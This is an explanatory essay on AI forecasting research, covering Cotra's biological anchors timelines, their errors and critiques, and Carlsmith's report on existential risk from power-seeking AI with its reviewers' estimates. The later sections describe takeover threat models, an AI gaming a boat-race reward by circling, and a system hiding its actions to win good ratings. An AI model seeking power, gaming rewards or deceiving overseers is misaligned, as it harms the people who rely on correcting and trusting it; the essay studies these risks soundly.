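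Computers in 2020 already reached the estimates Carlsmith found most plausible. The V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷. He warned that this didn't mean AI as capable as a person was coming soon. The machines also needed enough memory, and somebody had to train a system that could use them.

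He published the report at three lengths, so a busy reader could stop after the executive summary. At the end he listed projects for other people, which he said also catalogued his main uncertainties. The most ambitious was to simulate a simple animal such as the roundworm *C. elegans* in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, then see how far the simulation could be simplified. Cotra has said outsiders take up questions from lists like this. She recommends doing so to find out whether you enjoy the work and perhaps get noticed by an employer, since all you need is a desk and a computer.

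### Saying what each claim rests on

Carlsmith readily said which numbers he had made up, which fits a style that Open Philanthropy encouraged. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher there, set out guidelines for this style in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) to help readers decide how far an analysis should change their minds. He thought scientific papers did some of this well, for example by describing their methods and sharing data. But many give little indication of how confident the authors are in each claim, and some cite an entire book without a page number.

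His three main recommendations are that authors open with a summary that links each point to the fuller argument, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and say how confident they are in their major claims and what support they have for them. Words such as "likely" are often enough to express confidence, but he recommends giving a probability when a claim is important enough, because readers interpret such words differently.

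His list of kinds of support runs from careful examination of studies the author feels qualified to judge, through a quick skim of studies he can barely assess, to expert opinion he can't evaluate and vague impressions from conversations. The list is especially relevant to generalists, because someone working across several fields will often have to rely on the weaker kinds. An ordinary citation looks the same whether the author has checked the statistics or only read the abstract.

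The guidelines on Open Philanthropy's website include examples from Muehlhauser's own reports. In one on insomnia treatments, he wrote that a cheaper way of measuring sleep correlates well with the standard laboratory test, but began the sentence "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". He guessed what some new trials would cost and said that the numbers came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought he had found nearly all the systematic reviews on the subject. In a footnote, he said he was 70 per cent confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a certain kind, which someone could check by searching again.

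Muehlhauser's report on consciousness gave probabilities that cows, chickens and other animals are conscious, but he said he had little reason to think his judgements on the subject were well calibrated. He also said that he had accepted four controversial assumptions about consciousness before he started, and that studying the arguments had left him more convinced of them. He wrote that this might be because the arguments were good, or because he was as prone to confirmation bias as nearly everyone else. Knowing this, readers can avoid mistaking the assumptions for findings.

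All this takes time. Muehlhauser's model of thoroughness was GiveWell's review of a malaria charity, which had 125 endnotes, and he thought most analysts shouldn't go that far. Carlsmith wrote more than 660. These notes let a determined reader trace his reasoning, but few people will check more than a handful.

Candour does not make an estimate more accurate. If Carlsmith's sense of what neuroscientists believe is wrong, it is still wrong when he labels it as an impression. But a neuroscientist who reads the report can see from the label where to look for a mistake.

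### What is the work like?

Cotra found it hard to know when she had finished. Established academic fields teach new members what counts as a publishable piece of work, and she told 80,000 Hours that some people call this a "publon". Her own work had no such standard, and there was almost always more research to do than she had expected. She didn't regret most of the extra work on her timelines report, but she thought you could also spend a long time on details that teach you very little.

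In the 2021 question session, she called it demoralising to put in a lot of work and end up with an answer that was "still hopelessly subjective". She also thought that if she worried less about experts thinking she was dumb for missing something, she could judge more sensibly which points deserved more research, and write more freely without getting bogged down in how to caveat everything. This worry is a side effect of writing about other people's subjects. Caveats help the reader when they show where an argument is weak, but anxious authors will also add them to protect themselves.

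Some skills carry over from one subject to the next. Cotra says many Open Philanthropy researchers specialised in back-of-the-envelope calculations and applied them in several fields. She got better at looking for a shortcut to the main answer instead of investigating every sub-question. She learned mostly by doing the job, with little deliberate practice in forecasting or memorising facts.

She chose her approach largely by where she could make progress, since many methods that look attractive in theory lead nowhere. One participant in the session replied that this risked searching under a lamppost because that is where the light is. She often made her probability distributions wider than felt reasonable, to allow for things she hadn't thought of, but found that thinking further about such things tended to bring diminishing returns. Wider distributions are a sensible precaution, but they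 don't show whether the true answer is likely to be higher or lower.

Few colleagues may end up reading the report. Cotra described Open Philanthropy as siloed, with one person thinking about timelines and another about biosecurity, which made it very hard for them to follow each other's work. People often found that hardly anyone besides their manager and a few decision-makers read a report they had worked hard on, which she thought could be disheartening. This may not matter to a funder that only wants advice for those few people, but it leaves few colleagues in a position to notice an error.

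Researchers at Forethought have more company. When the group was recruiting in 2025, it had nine staff, six of them researchers, and several described their work publicly. Two people often try to make sense of a confusing issue together at a whiteboard. Colleagues comment on one another's drafts every week. One researcher said the usual pattern was to read and think, write a reasonably coherent document, collect comments and write another. The same researcher wanted more open-ended conversations and more sessions where people test their ideas by making a series of quick predictions.

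Generalist researchers have a lot of freedom over what to study. One had chosen nearly all of their own recent projects, but still felt drawn towards topics that colleagues would approve of and sometimes had to resist this. Another had spent a couple of years doing AI governance research independently, when looking for new projects and juggling several at once made it hard to think properly. They thought their work had improved a great deal since joining the team. These accounts were partly meant to attract applicants, so they are probably a little rosy, though they also include some criticisms, such as that the team's views were too alike.

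A third researcher, who had joined Forethought about six weeks earlier, used to do empirical research and sometimes missed getting quick feedback from reality. The new work could feel like "just writing in Google Docs with unclear prospects of getting anywhere". A colleague said that the freedom Forethought gives researchers to look for the most important questions and work on them can also be uncomfortable, because anyone who feels they aren't doing something useful has no excuse.

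## How did the biological anchors report forecast AI, and what did it get wrong?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, commonly called Bio Anchors, estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Many people who follow the subject now expect it much sooner, and they have argued about where the calculation went wrong.

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a single model whose copies, working in large numbers, would transform the world. She didn't try to date every kind of AI that might do so. *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, explains that the answer to her question depends on how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and when somebody could pay for it.

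Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and both evolution and childhood can be seen as training it. She called the quantities she took from these comparisons "anchors".

### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) gave most weight to three "neural network" anchors, which start from the brain's computing power. She used Carlsmith's work to estimate that power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in a second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second.

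The rest of the calculation comes from machine learning. A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, Cotra estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Bigger networks need more training examples, and experiments suggested that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. Her formula was:

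training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, where K and α are constants she estimated from theory and experiments, with α around 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. With her middle values for everything else, the total is about 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second of H.

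Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once. She thought models trained this way could do much useful work, such as answering customer service calls and completing code. But a transformative model might also need abilities such as learning a new skill over several months, and a single training example of that could last months. She considered values of H from one second to several years plausible, so the longest was about a hundred million times the shortest.

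Mixing long and short examples doesn't remove the problem. In one of Cotra's illustrations, the training covers skills with horizons from one second to 32 years. If 80 per cent of the data goes to the shortest skills, 80 per cent of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20 per cent, the average is 4.4 years. Cotra couldn't say which share was nearer the truth, and she found that much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she talked to came from different intuitions about this.

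She therefore split the range into short (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to 32 years) horizons, and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three more anchors, which she had investigated more briefly.

| Anchor | Main disciplines | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Neuroscience | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Neuroscience, machine learning | 10³¹ | 20% |
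| Genome | Genetics, neuroscience, machine learning | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Neuroscience, machine learning | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Neuroscience, machine learning | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Evolutionary biology, neuroscience | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | None | Not estimated | 10% |

Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because existing models already needed far more experience than people do. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Even so, the anchor implied a substantial chance that someone could already have built transformative AI for about the price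 of AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft and cost around $1 million to train. Well-funded companies had not done so, which Cotra took as evidence against very low computation requirements. Cotra therefore cut off the bottom of each distribution and gave the lifetime anchor little weight.

The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, because evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra was sceptical, citing mice, whose genome is about as big as ours. If genome size set the cost, training a model to pick up new video games quickly should have cost about $2.25 million, but various attempts to produce one had failed.

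For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. She meant this estimate to be generous. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than the world's early animals performed in one second, yet it could do far more than a primitive jellyfish. Cotra thought there was a 90 per cent chance that this much computation or less would be enough, and she could see a case for 75 per cent but not for 50.

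Cotra weighted each hypothesis by how likely she judged it to describe the working approach that needs the least computation. She gave reasons for the weights but no formula.

### When could anyone afford it?

The price of a training run depends on three trends. One is how much companies or governments will spend, which is a question for economists and economic historians. Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, then to double in price every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. She based that ceiling on projects such as the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

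Hardware prices fall within chip engineers' expertise. Cotra assumed that the price of a given amount of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of about a million.

The remaining trend, from the field of machine learning, is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative model would halve every two to three years, with a limit that depended on the anchor.

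Combining all this gave a 10 per cent chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought plausible medians ranged from 2040 to 2080.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the trends. Suppose a training run needs a million times more effective compute than developers can afford today. Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic they can buy, multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Spending grows by 41 per cent a year and the arithmetic each dollar buys grows by 32 per cent, which correspond to Cotra's doubling times of two years and two and a half years. The two cases differ only in algorithmic progress, which is 30 per cent a year in the slow case and 200 per cent in the fast one.

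slow: 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.30 = 2.42 times a year, so a millionfold takes about 16 years

fast: 1.41 × 1.32 × 3.00 = 5.58 times a year, so a millionfold takes about 8 years

An error in the target matters less than an error in a growth rate, which compounds every year. If the target were off by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only about eight years in the slow case and four in the fast one. Cotra spent most of her effort on the anchors, which differ by much more than a factor of 1,000.

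### Ten years sooner

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her original report had given only about 15 per cent by 2036. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

She had lowered her bar for what would count as transformative, and she thought it more likely than before that training on short-horizon tasks would be enough. Progress had also been faster than she expected. She mentioned possible regulation and the difficulty of turning AI capabilities into economic impact as reasons transformative AI might arrive later.

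Cotra had already named two possible errors during the 2021 question session on the EA Forum. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, asked her to suppose that transformative AI had arrived in 2025 and say what she had got wrong. She answered that a horizon of about one word had probably been enough, and that the model had needed only about 10 trillion parameters, 30 times fewer than her middle estimate. She didn't mention algorithmic progress, but even a threefold improvement every year would have amounted to a factor of only about 80 in four years, far too little to explain such an early arrival.

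Kokotajlo thought the report was by far the best work on the subject, but his own median was about 2032. He accepted the model's structure and disagreed about how much compute training would take. One objection is that if the same spreadsheet can produce 2032 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people's numbers follow from their intuitions. Kokotajlo has since said that playing with the model changed his intuitions. Both can be true, but his claim is hard for anyone else to check.

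### Does biology tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that the whole approach was a mistake. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Much of the essay is imaginary conversations with people who had used biology to predict when AGI would arrive, starting with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected it for about 2010.

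Yudkowsky argued that machines and brains use resources too differently for us to estimate one's needs from the other's. For example, nobody would predict that AI would arrive once computers could draw as much power as the brain. He argued that the amount of compute an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand the problem, and that we can't estimate it from the amount evolution used.

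He also thought that people can sometimes foresee a technology but can almost never say when it will arrive, at least until it is about two years away. Some people had foreseen nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, and his own understanding of the field made him suspect that Cotra's dates were too late. He thought researchers would keep looking for better methods than those of 2020, and that if the existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a replacement first.

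Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager, replied that critics had misunderstood the method's purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard but still found the report very useful. A forecast based on training one huge model by brute force can suggest a date by which AI is likely to have arrived, even if someone finds a quicker route. Epoch AI similarly calls it a possible "soft upper bound".

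This is a reasonable way to use the report, but Cotra also treated the 2050 median as her best guess. She wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been roughly close to her overall view when she finished it. Yudkowsky had also anticipated the reply that the forecast is only an upper bound. His imaginary Open Philanthropy researcher calls it a soft upper bound, and the two of them then discuss whether our ignorance of how to build AI might make it require far more computation than biology suggests. If it did, 2050 would not be a reliable upper bound either.

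The anchors' medians range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so they can't have constrained the forecast very tightly. Yudkowsky's argument that they gave Cotra no information at all is stronger against the genome and evolution anchors than against the neural network anchors, which take only one number from the brain, its computing power, and base the rest on experience with real networks.

### What went wrong with the date?

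The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed this dispute in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022) and returned to it with data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that Cotra had been right about many things her critics doubted, including that more compute would produce better AI and that progress would be fairly smooth and measurable. But he no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible, since people who expect current methods to work now mostly give dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. AGI hadn't arrived when he wrote, so he was comparing Cotra's forecast with later forecasts.

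Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model. Tom Davidson had built that version at Open Philanthropy to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's figures for the period since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending growth and hardware prices, but had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their large error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year, when the measured rate was about 200 per cent.

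A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor calls for 3 × 10³⁴. Developers would close that gap around 2050 at the slow rate in the invented example above, after 30 years, or around 2035 at the fast rate, after 15. The 2050 date matches Cotra's median partly by luck, since the calculation ignores her ceilings and the early jump in spending. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's more elaborate model, it gave 2030.

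Algorithmic progress doesn't account for all of this. By Epoch's figures, the physical compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, while Cotra's long-run growth rates for spending and hardware combine to a factor of less than 1.9. She did expect spending to jump before 2025, so the comparison is a little unfair to her. Even so, Alexander judged her other inputs somewhat generously. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an earlier comparison with the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, found that her hardware forecast was already inaccurate and that her figure for the most expensive run of 2025 was much higher than estimates at the time.

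Cotra acknowledged that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, which had done unusually well in 2012 at recognising objects in ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, though this trend rests on only six networks.

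Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two or three years. Researchers had been competing directly on ImageNet, but no one could compete directly on making transformative AI cheaper to train, because it didn't exist. She thought this would make progress slower. She said that there was massive room for judgement, and that some readers would prefer to shorten the halving time instead.

Alexander blames the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and he says that matching AlexNet was an easy one, where researchers had already made the simplest improvements. There is probably something in this, but image recognition as such can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later analysed about a hundred networks on the same set of photographs, and found that better algorithms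 contributed the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. Putting each rate into the invented example, with spending and hardware unchanged, gives these results:

| Source of the rate | Algorithmic progress per year | Years to a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, after adjustment | 30% | 16 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 68% | 12 |
| Epoch AI's later ImageNet study | 152% | 9 |
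| Recent rate, as Alexander gives it | 200% | 8 |

Nearly half of the eight-year difference comes from Cotra's own adjustment to the figure in her source. Without the adjustment, she would still have been wrong, but by much less.

### The case against forgiving the report

Alexander judged the report fairly kindly. He thought that correcting one or two numbers would have made its forecast look prescient six years later, and he found this encouraging for forecasting in general. A critic on LessWrong replied that he was too lenient with Cotra.

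Part of the disagreement is over whether Yudkowsky's new method had appeared. Since 2024, AI companies have improved their models partly by letting them reason at length before answering, which uses more compute when the model runs rather than during training. The critic estimated that GPT-5 had used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. In the critic's view, much of the recent speed-up came from a source that Cotra's model left out, as Yudkowsky had warned. Alexander had considered the same development and thought it too small to count as a new paradigm. One commenter agreed with Alexander, arguing that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

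Cotra's forecast assumed existing methods, and it isn't clear how much those methods have to change before the forecast is refuted. Reasoning models fit her forecast in that they are still large neural networks that needed enormous training runs. But she counted only training compute, and a model that can also improve its answers by reasoning for longer may become transformative with less training than she assumed.

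The critic also objected to averaging the anchors. Alexander had pointed out that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel, so the estimate hardly changes if you keep only the medium-horizon one. The critic compared this to an economist giving the prime minister a growth forecast that includes a 10 per cent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 per cent chance of help from aliens. Those extremes might cancel too, but the prime minister would wonder about the rest of the forecast. Averaging removes random error from several decent estimates of the same thing, but it is much less useful if the process that produced them has little connection to reality. The critic thought an anchor consisting mostly of nematodes was a sign of this problem.

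This is a fair criticism of the evolution anchor, though Cotra gave that anchor only 10 per cent of the weight and used it mainly as an outer limit. The criticism doesn't explain the forecast's late date. The error Crox found was in an ordinary trend backed by published data and had little to do with the speculative biology.

Alexander may also have been wrong to think that recent results had ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis, one of the better anchors. He reasoned that AI systems can already complete most tasks that take people a few seconds, but are not AGI. But Cotra's horizon measures how long a training example lasts, not how long a task the finished model can do. Companies train language models largely by having them predict the next word, and these models can complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports the short horizons, to which Cotra gave 20 per cent.

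### Would a specialist have done better?

The mistake was in the part of the model closest to Cotra's training. She had studied computer science at Berkeley and had to rely on other people for the neuroscience, genetics and evolutionary biology, which contributed little to the error. She spent most of her time on the compute requirement, where she was most uncertain, and relatively little on the trends, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also observed in 2022.

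A specialist in algorithmic efficiency would surely have spent longer on the topic. Hernandez and Brown had also found that some language and game-playing systems had improved faster than the image classifiers. The systems of 2020 that looked most like a step towards transformative AI were language models, so a specialist might well have seen a reason to raise the estimate, or at least to leave it alone. That would have removed much of the error.

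But there was hardly any specialist literature to know. Cotra was aware of only one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress systematically, a 2013 study by Katja Grace that mostly covered problems outside machine learning. She asked Paul Christiano, a machine learning researcher and one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, who thought the study's results were consistent with halving times of between 13 and 36 months. Cotra assumed no halving time slower than 36 months for her neural network anchors, so an expert had effectively told her that her figure was reasonable.

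AI specialists as a whole would not have corrected the report's date either. In a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2017, machine learning researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. That is later than Cotra's median, although the survey also set a higher bar. Karnofsky thought there were signs that these researchers had not considered the questions very hard. Some people at the leading AI companies expected AGI much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been predicting for about a decade that it would arrive in the late 2020s. Several researchers told Cotra that the short-horizon view was plausible, meaning that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training computation. She still thought the medium-horizon hypothesis more likely.

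It is easier to pick out the right specialists now than it was in 2020, when a funder would have had to choose between the small group building large models and the larger number of researchers who thought AGI was decades away. The builders knew more about how quickly methods were improving, but they also had reasons to be enthusiastic about their own work.

Forecasting skill didn't solve the problem. The 2022 tournament included subject experts and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters' timelines were longer than those from Cotra's model, even when the model used the tournament's own inputs.

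A few outside readers spotted the weakness. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and mentioned how little research lay behind the one for algorithmic progress, though he worried more about whether hardware prices would keep falling. In 2022, with two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety group Apollo Research, argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also noticed that she had given the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but the trends only single values. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, before the report came out (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*), but he mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach.

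Hobbhahn's suggestion required no special knowledge of algorithms. If Cotra had let the halving time vary between, say, nine months and three years, the model would have given early dates a higher probability, and she would have seen that this input deserved closer study. Instead, the report gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

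Specialists still disagree about how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, argues that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because much of the saving may come from better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds up the known innovations in language models and finds that many contributed very little. By contrast, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall sixtyfold in a year, though one objection to this estimate is that its results span a very wide range.

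## How was the report on power-seeking AI received by its reviewers?

Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, drawing on work on the brain by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith himself examined whether people would then lose control of it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance that such a loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review his draft and give their own probabilities, which ranged from one in five million to above 77 per cent.

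The report was part of Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations, but Carlsmith wrote in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that it gave his own "rough, unstable" views, not his employer's.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's worry starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

He limited his argument to what he called APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives (agentic planning). They plan with models of the world that are accurate enough to represent what they could achieve with power over people (strategic awareness).

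Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that people are still tempted to use | 40% | 21% |
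| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own forecast, which drew on Open Philanthropy's other investigations, and invited readers to substitute theirs. His main doubt about the second premise was that planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, and that collections of specialised programs might do most of the work instead.

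He found the third premise harder to judge. Developers often train a system towards something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In one case, developers rewarded a program for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. A more capable system might learn to get good ratings from people by hiding what it was doing. But Carlsmith thought that penalising visible power-seeking in training could do a lot to prevent it, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release.

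The trillion dollars in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought smaller accidents might come first and prompt people to act. He also saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and humans losing control everywhere, so he gave premise 5 only 40 per cent. He hadn't thought much about premise 6, which someone could reject by arguing that the AI systems would create a good future themselves.

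Modest changes to the premises have a large effect on the answer. If a reader adds 15 percentage points to each of the first five and treats the last as certain, the result is:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.55 × 1 ≈ 0.18

A reader who takes 15 percentage points off each of the six premises gets 0.8 per cent. These two readers' estimates differ by a factor of about 20, although neither reader differs much from Carlsmith on any single premise. When he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he said that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

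In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent. He didn't publish new numbers for the six premises alongside it, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

Other people used the premises to structure their own work. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches its claims to Carlsmith's and adds the condition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

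### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews. An academic economist who works on AI wrote another but declined to make it public in the same format. The table gives each reviewer's overall probability and the premise on which their estimate differed from Carlsmith's by the largest ratio.

| Reviewer | Field | Overall | Largest departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | AI alignment | over 77% | Alignment is hard: 95% |
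| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecasting | 65% | Disempowerment: 95% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecasting | 30% | Disempowerment: 80% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy | 12% | Alignment is hard: 65% |
| Neel Nanda | Machine learning | 9% | Alignment is hard: 70% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosophy | 3.5% | Trillion-dollar damage: 40% |
| David Wallace | Philosophy of physics | 2% | APS systems by 2070: 10% |
| Anonymous | Software engineering, in an AI research team | 2% | Trillion-dollar damage: 10% |
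| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics | 0.5% | APS systems by 2070: 25% |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | 0.4% | Alignment is hard: 15% |
| Anonymous | Academic computer science | under 0.001% | Existential catastrophe: far below 0.1% |
| David Thorstad | Philosophy | 0.00002% | Alignment is hard: 0.1% |

The reviewers' median estimate is about 3 per cent, not far from Carlsmith's, but the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Most of this gap comes from the two lowest estimates. The computer scientist may have misread the last premise, so that estimate probably deserves less weight.

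Thorstad gave 0.1 per cent to premise 3 and 0.5 per cent to premise 5, where Carlsmith gave 40 per cent to both. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's numbers for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his overall estimate would have been 0.7 per cent.

Wallace looks less worried than Carlsmith, but mainly because he thought APS systems probably wouldn't exist by 2070. If they do, his other estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that humanity loses power to them, while Carlsmith's imply about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe.

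The reviewers also gave reasons for doubting that the damage would spread. Aschenbrenner thought a failure would be relatively easy to correct as long as progress was gradual, because many developers would be competing and people could use other AI systems to help. He gave the last premise a probability of only 50 per cent, since the values of the uncorrected systems might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. Levinstein wanted more discussion of the balance of power between well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, and of the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily.

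Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a warning to help much less. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop laboratories from making dangerous viruses more dangerous. He also doubted there would be many warnings, because few systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone.

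Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the comments, found the virus example fairly compelling. But he pointed to the strong public reaction to nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island, and expected an AI disaster that killed 50 million people to lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war. He was considering revising premise 5, because a world in which AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to losing control than his estimate implied.

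### What did superforecasters think?

A separate exercise began in 2022 at the suggestion of the FTX Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, got reviews from 21 superforecasters, some of whom were also AI experts. The reviewers first wrote their forecasts alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and where other superforecasters added their own judgements. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

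Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compared the final medians with his original numbers:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
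| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 per cent, twice his figure. They were more optimistic than he was about what people would do next, which depends on governments and companies at least as much as on machine learning.

The superforecasters also answered some differently worded questions. They gave AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith wasn't sure the two definitions differ enough to explain such a large gap. The superforecasters gave a 6 per cent chance that AGI, if it arrives by 2070, will escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

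Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He also reasonably regarded premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, but their medians for the first five premises multiply to only 0.5 per cent, about a tenth of his own figure, so most of the disagreement is over those five premises.

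His point about their written arguments is weaker than it looks. As he acknowledged, much depends on how much weight to give each consideration, and good forecasters may have their biggest advantage in judging those weights. Their explanations wouldn't necessarily show that skill.

### Do six premises make the risk look smaller?

Soares thought that the form of Carlsmith's argument, which multiplies the probabilities of several claims, pushed the final probability down. A cautious person might give each uncertain claim about 50 per cent, which results in about 1.6 per cent with six claims and 12.5 per cent with three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from this effect, which he called the multi-stage fallacy.

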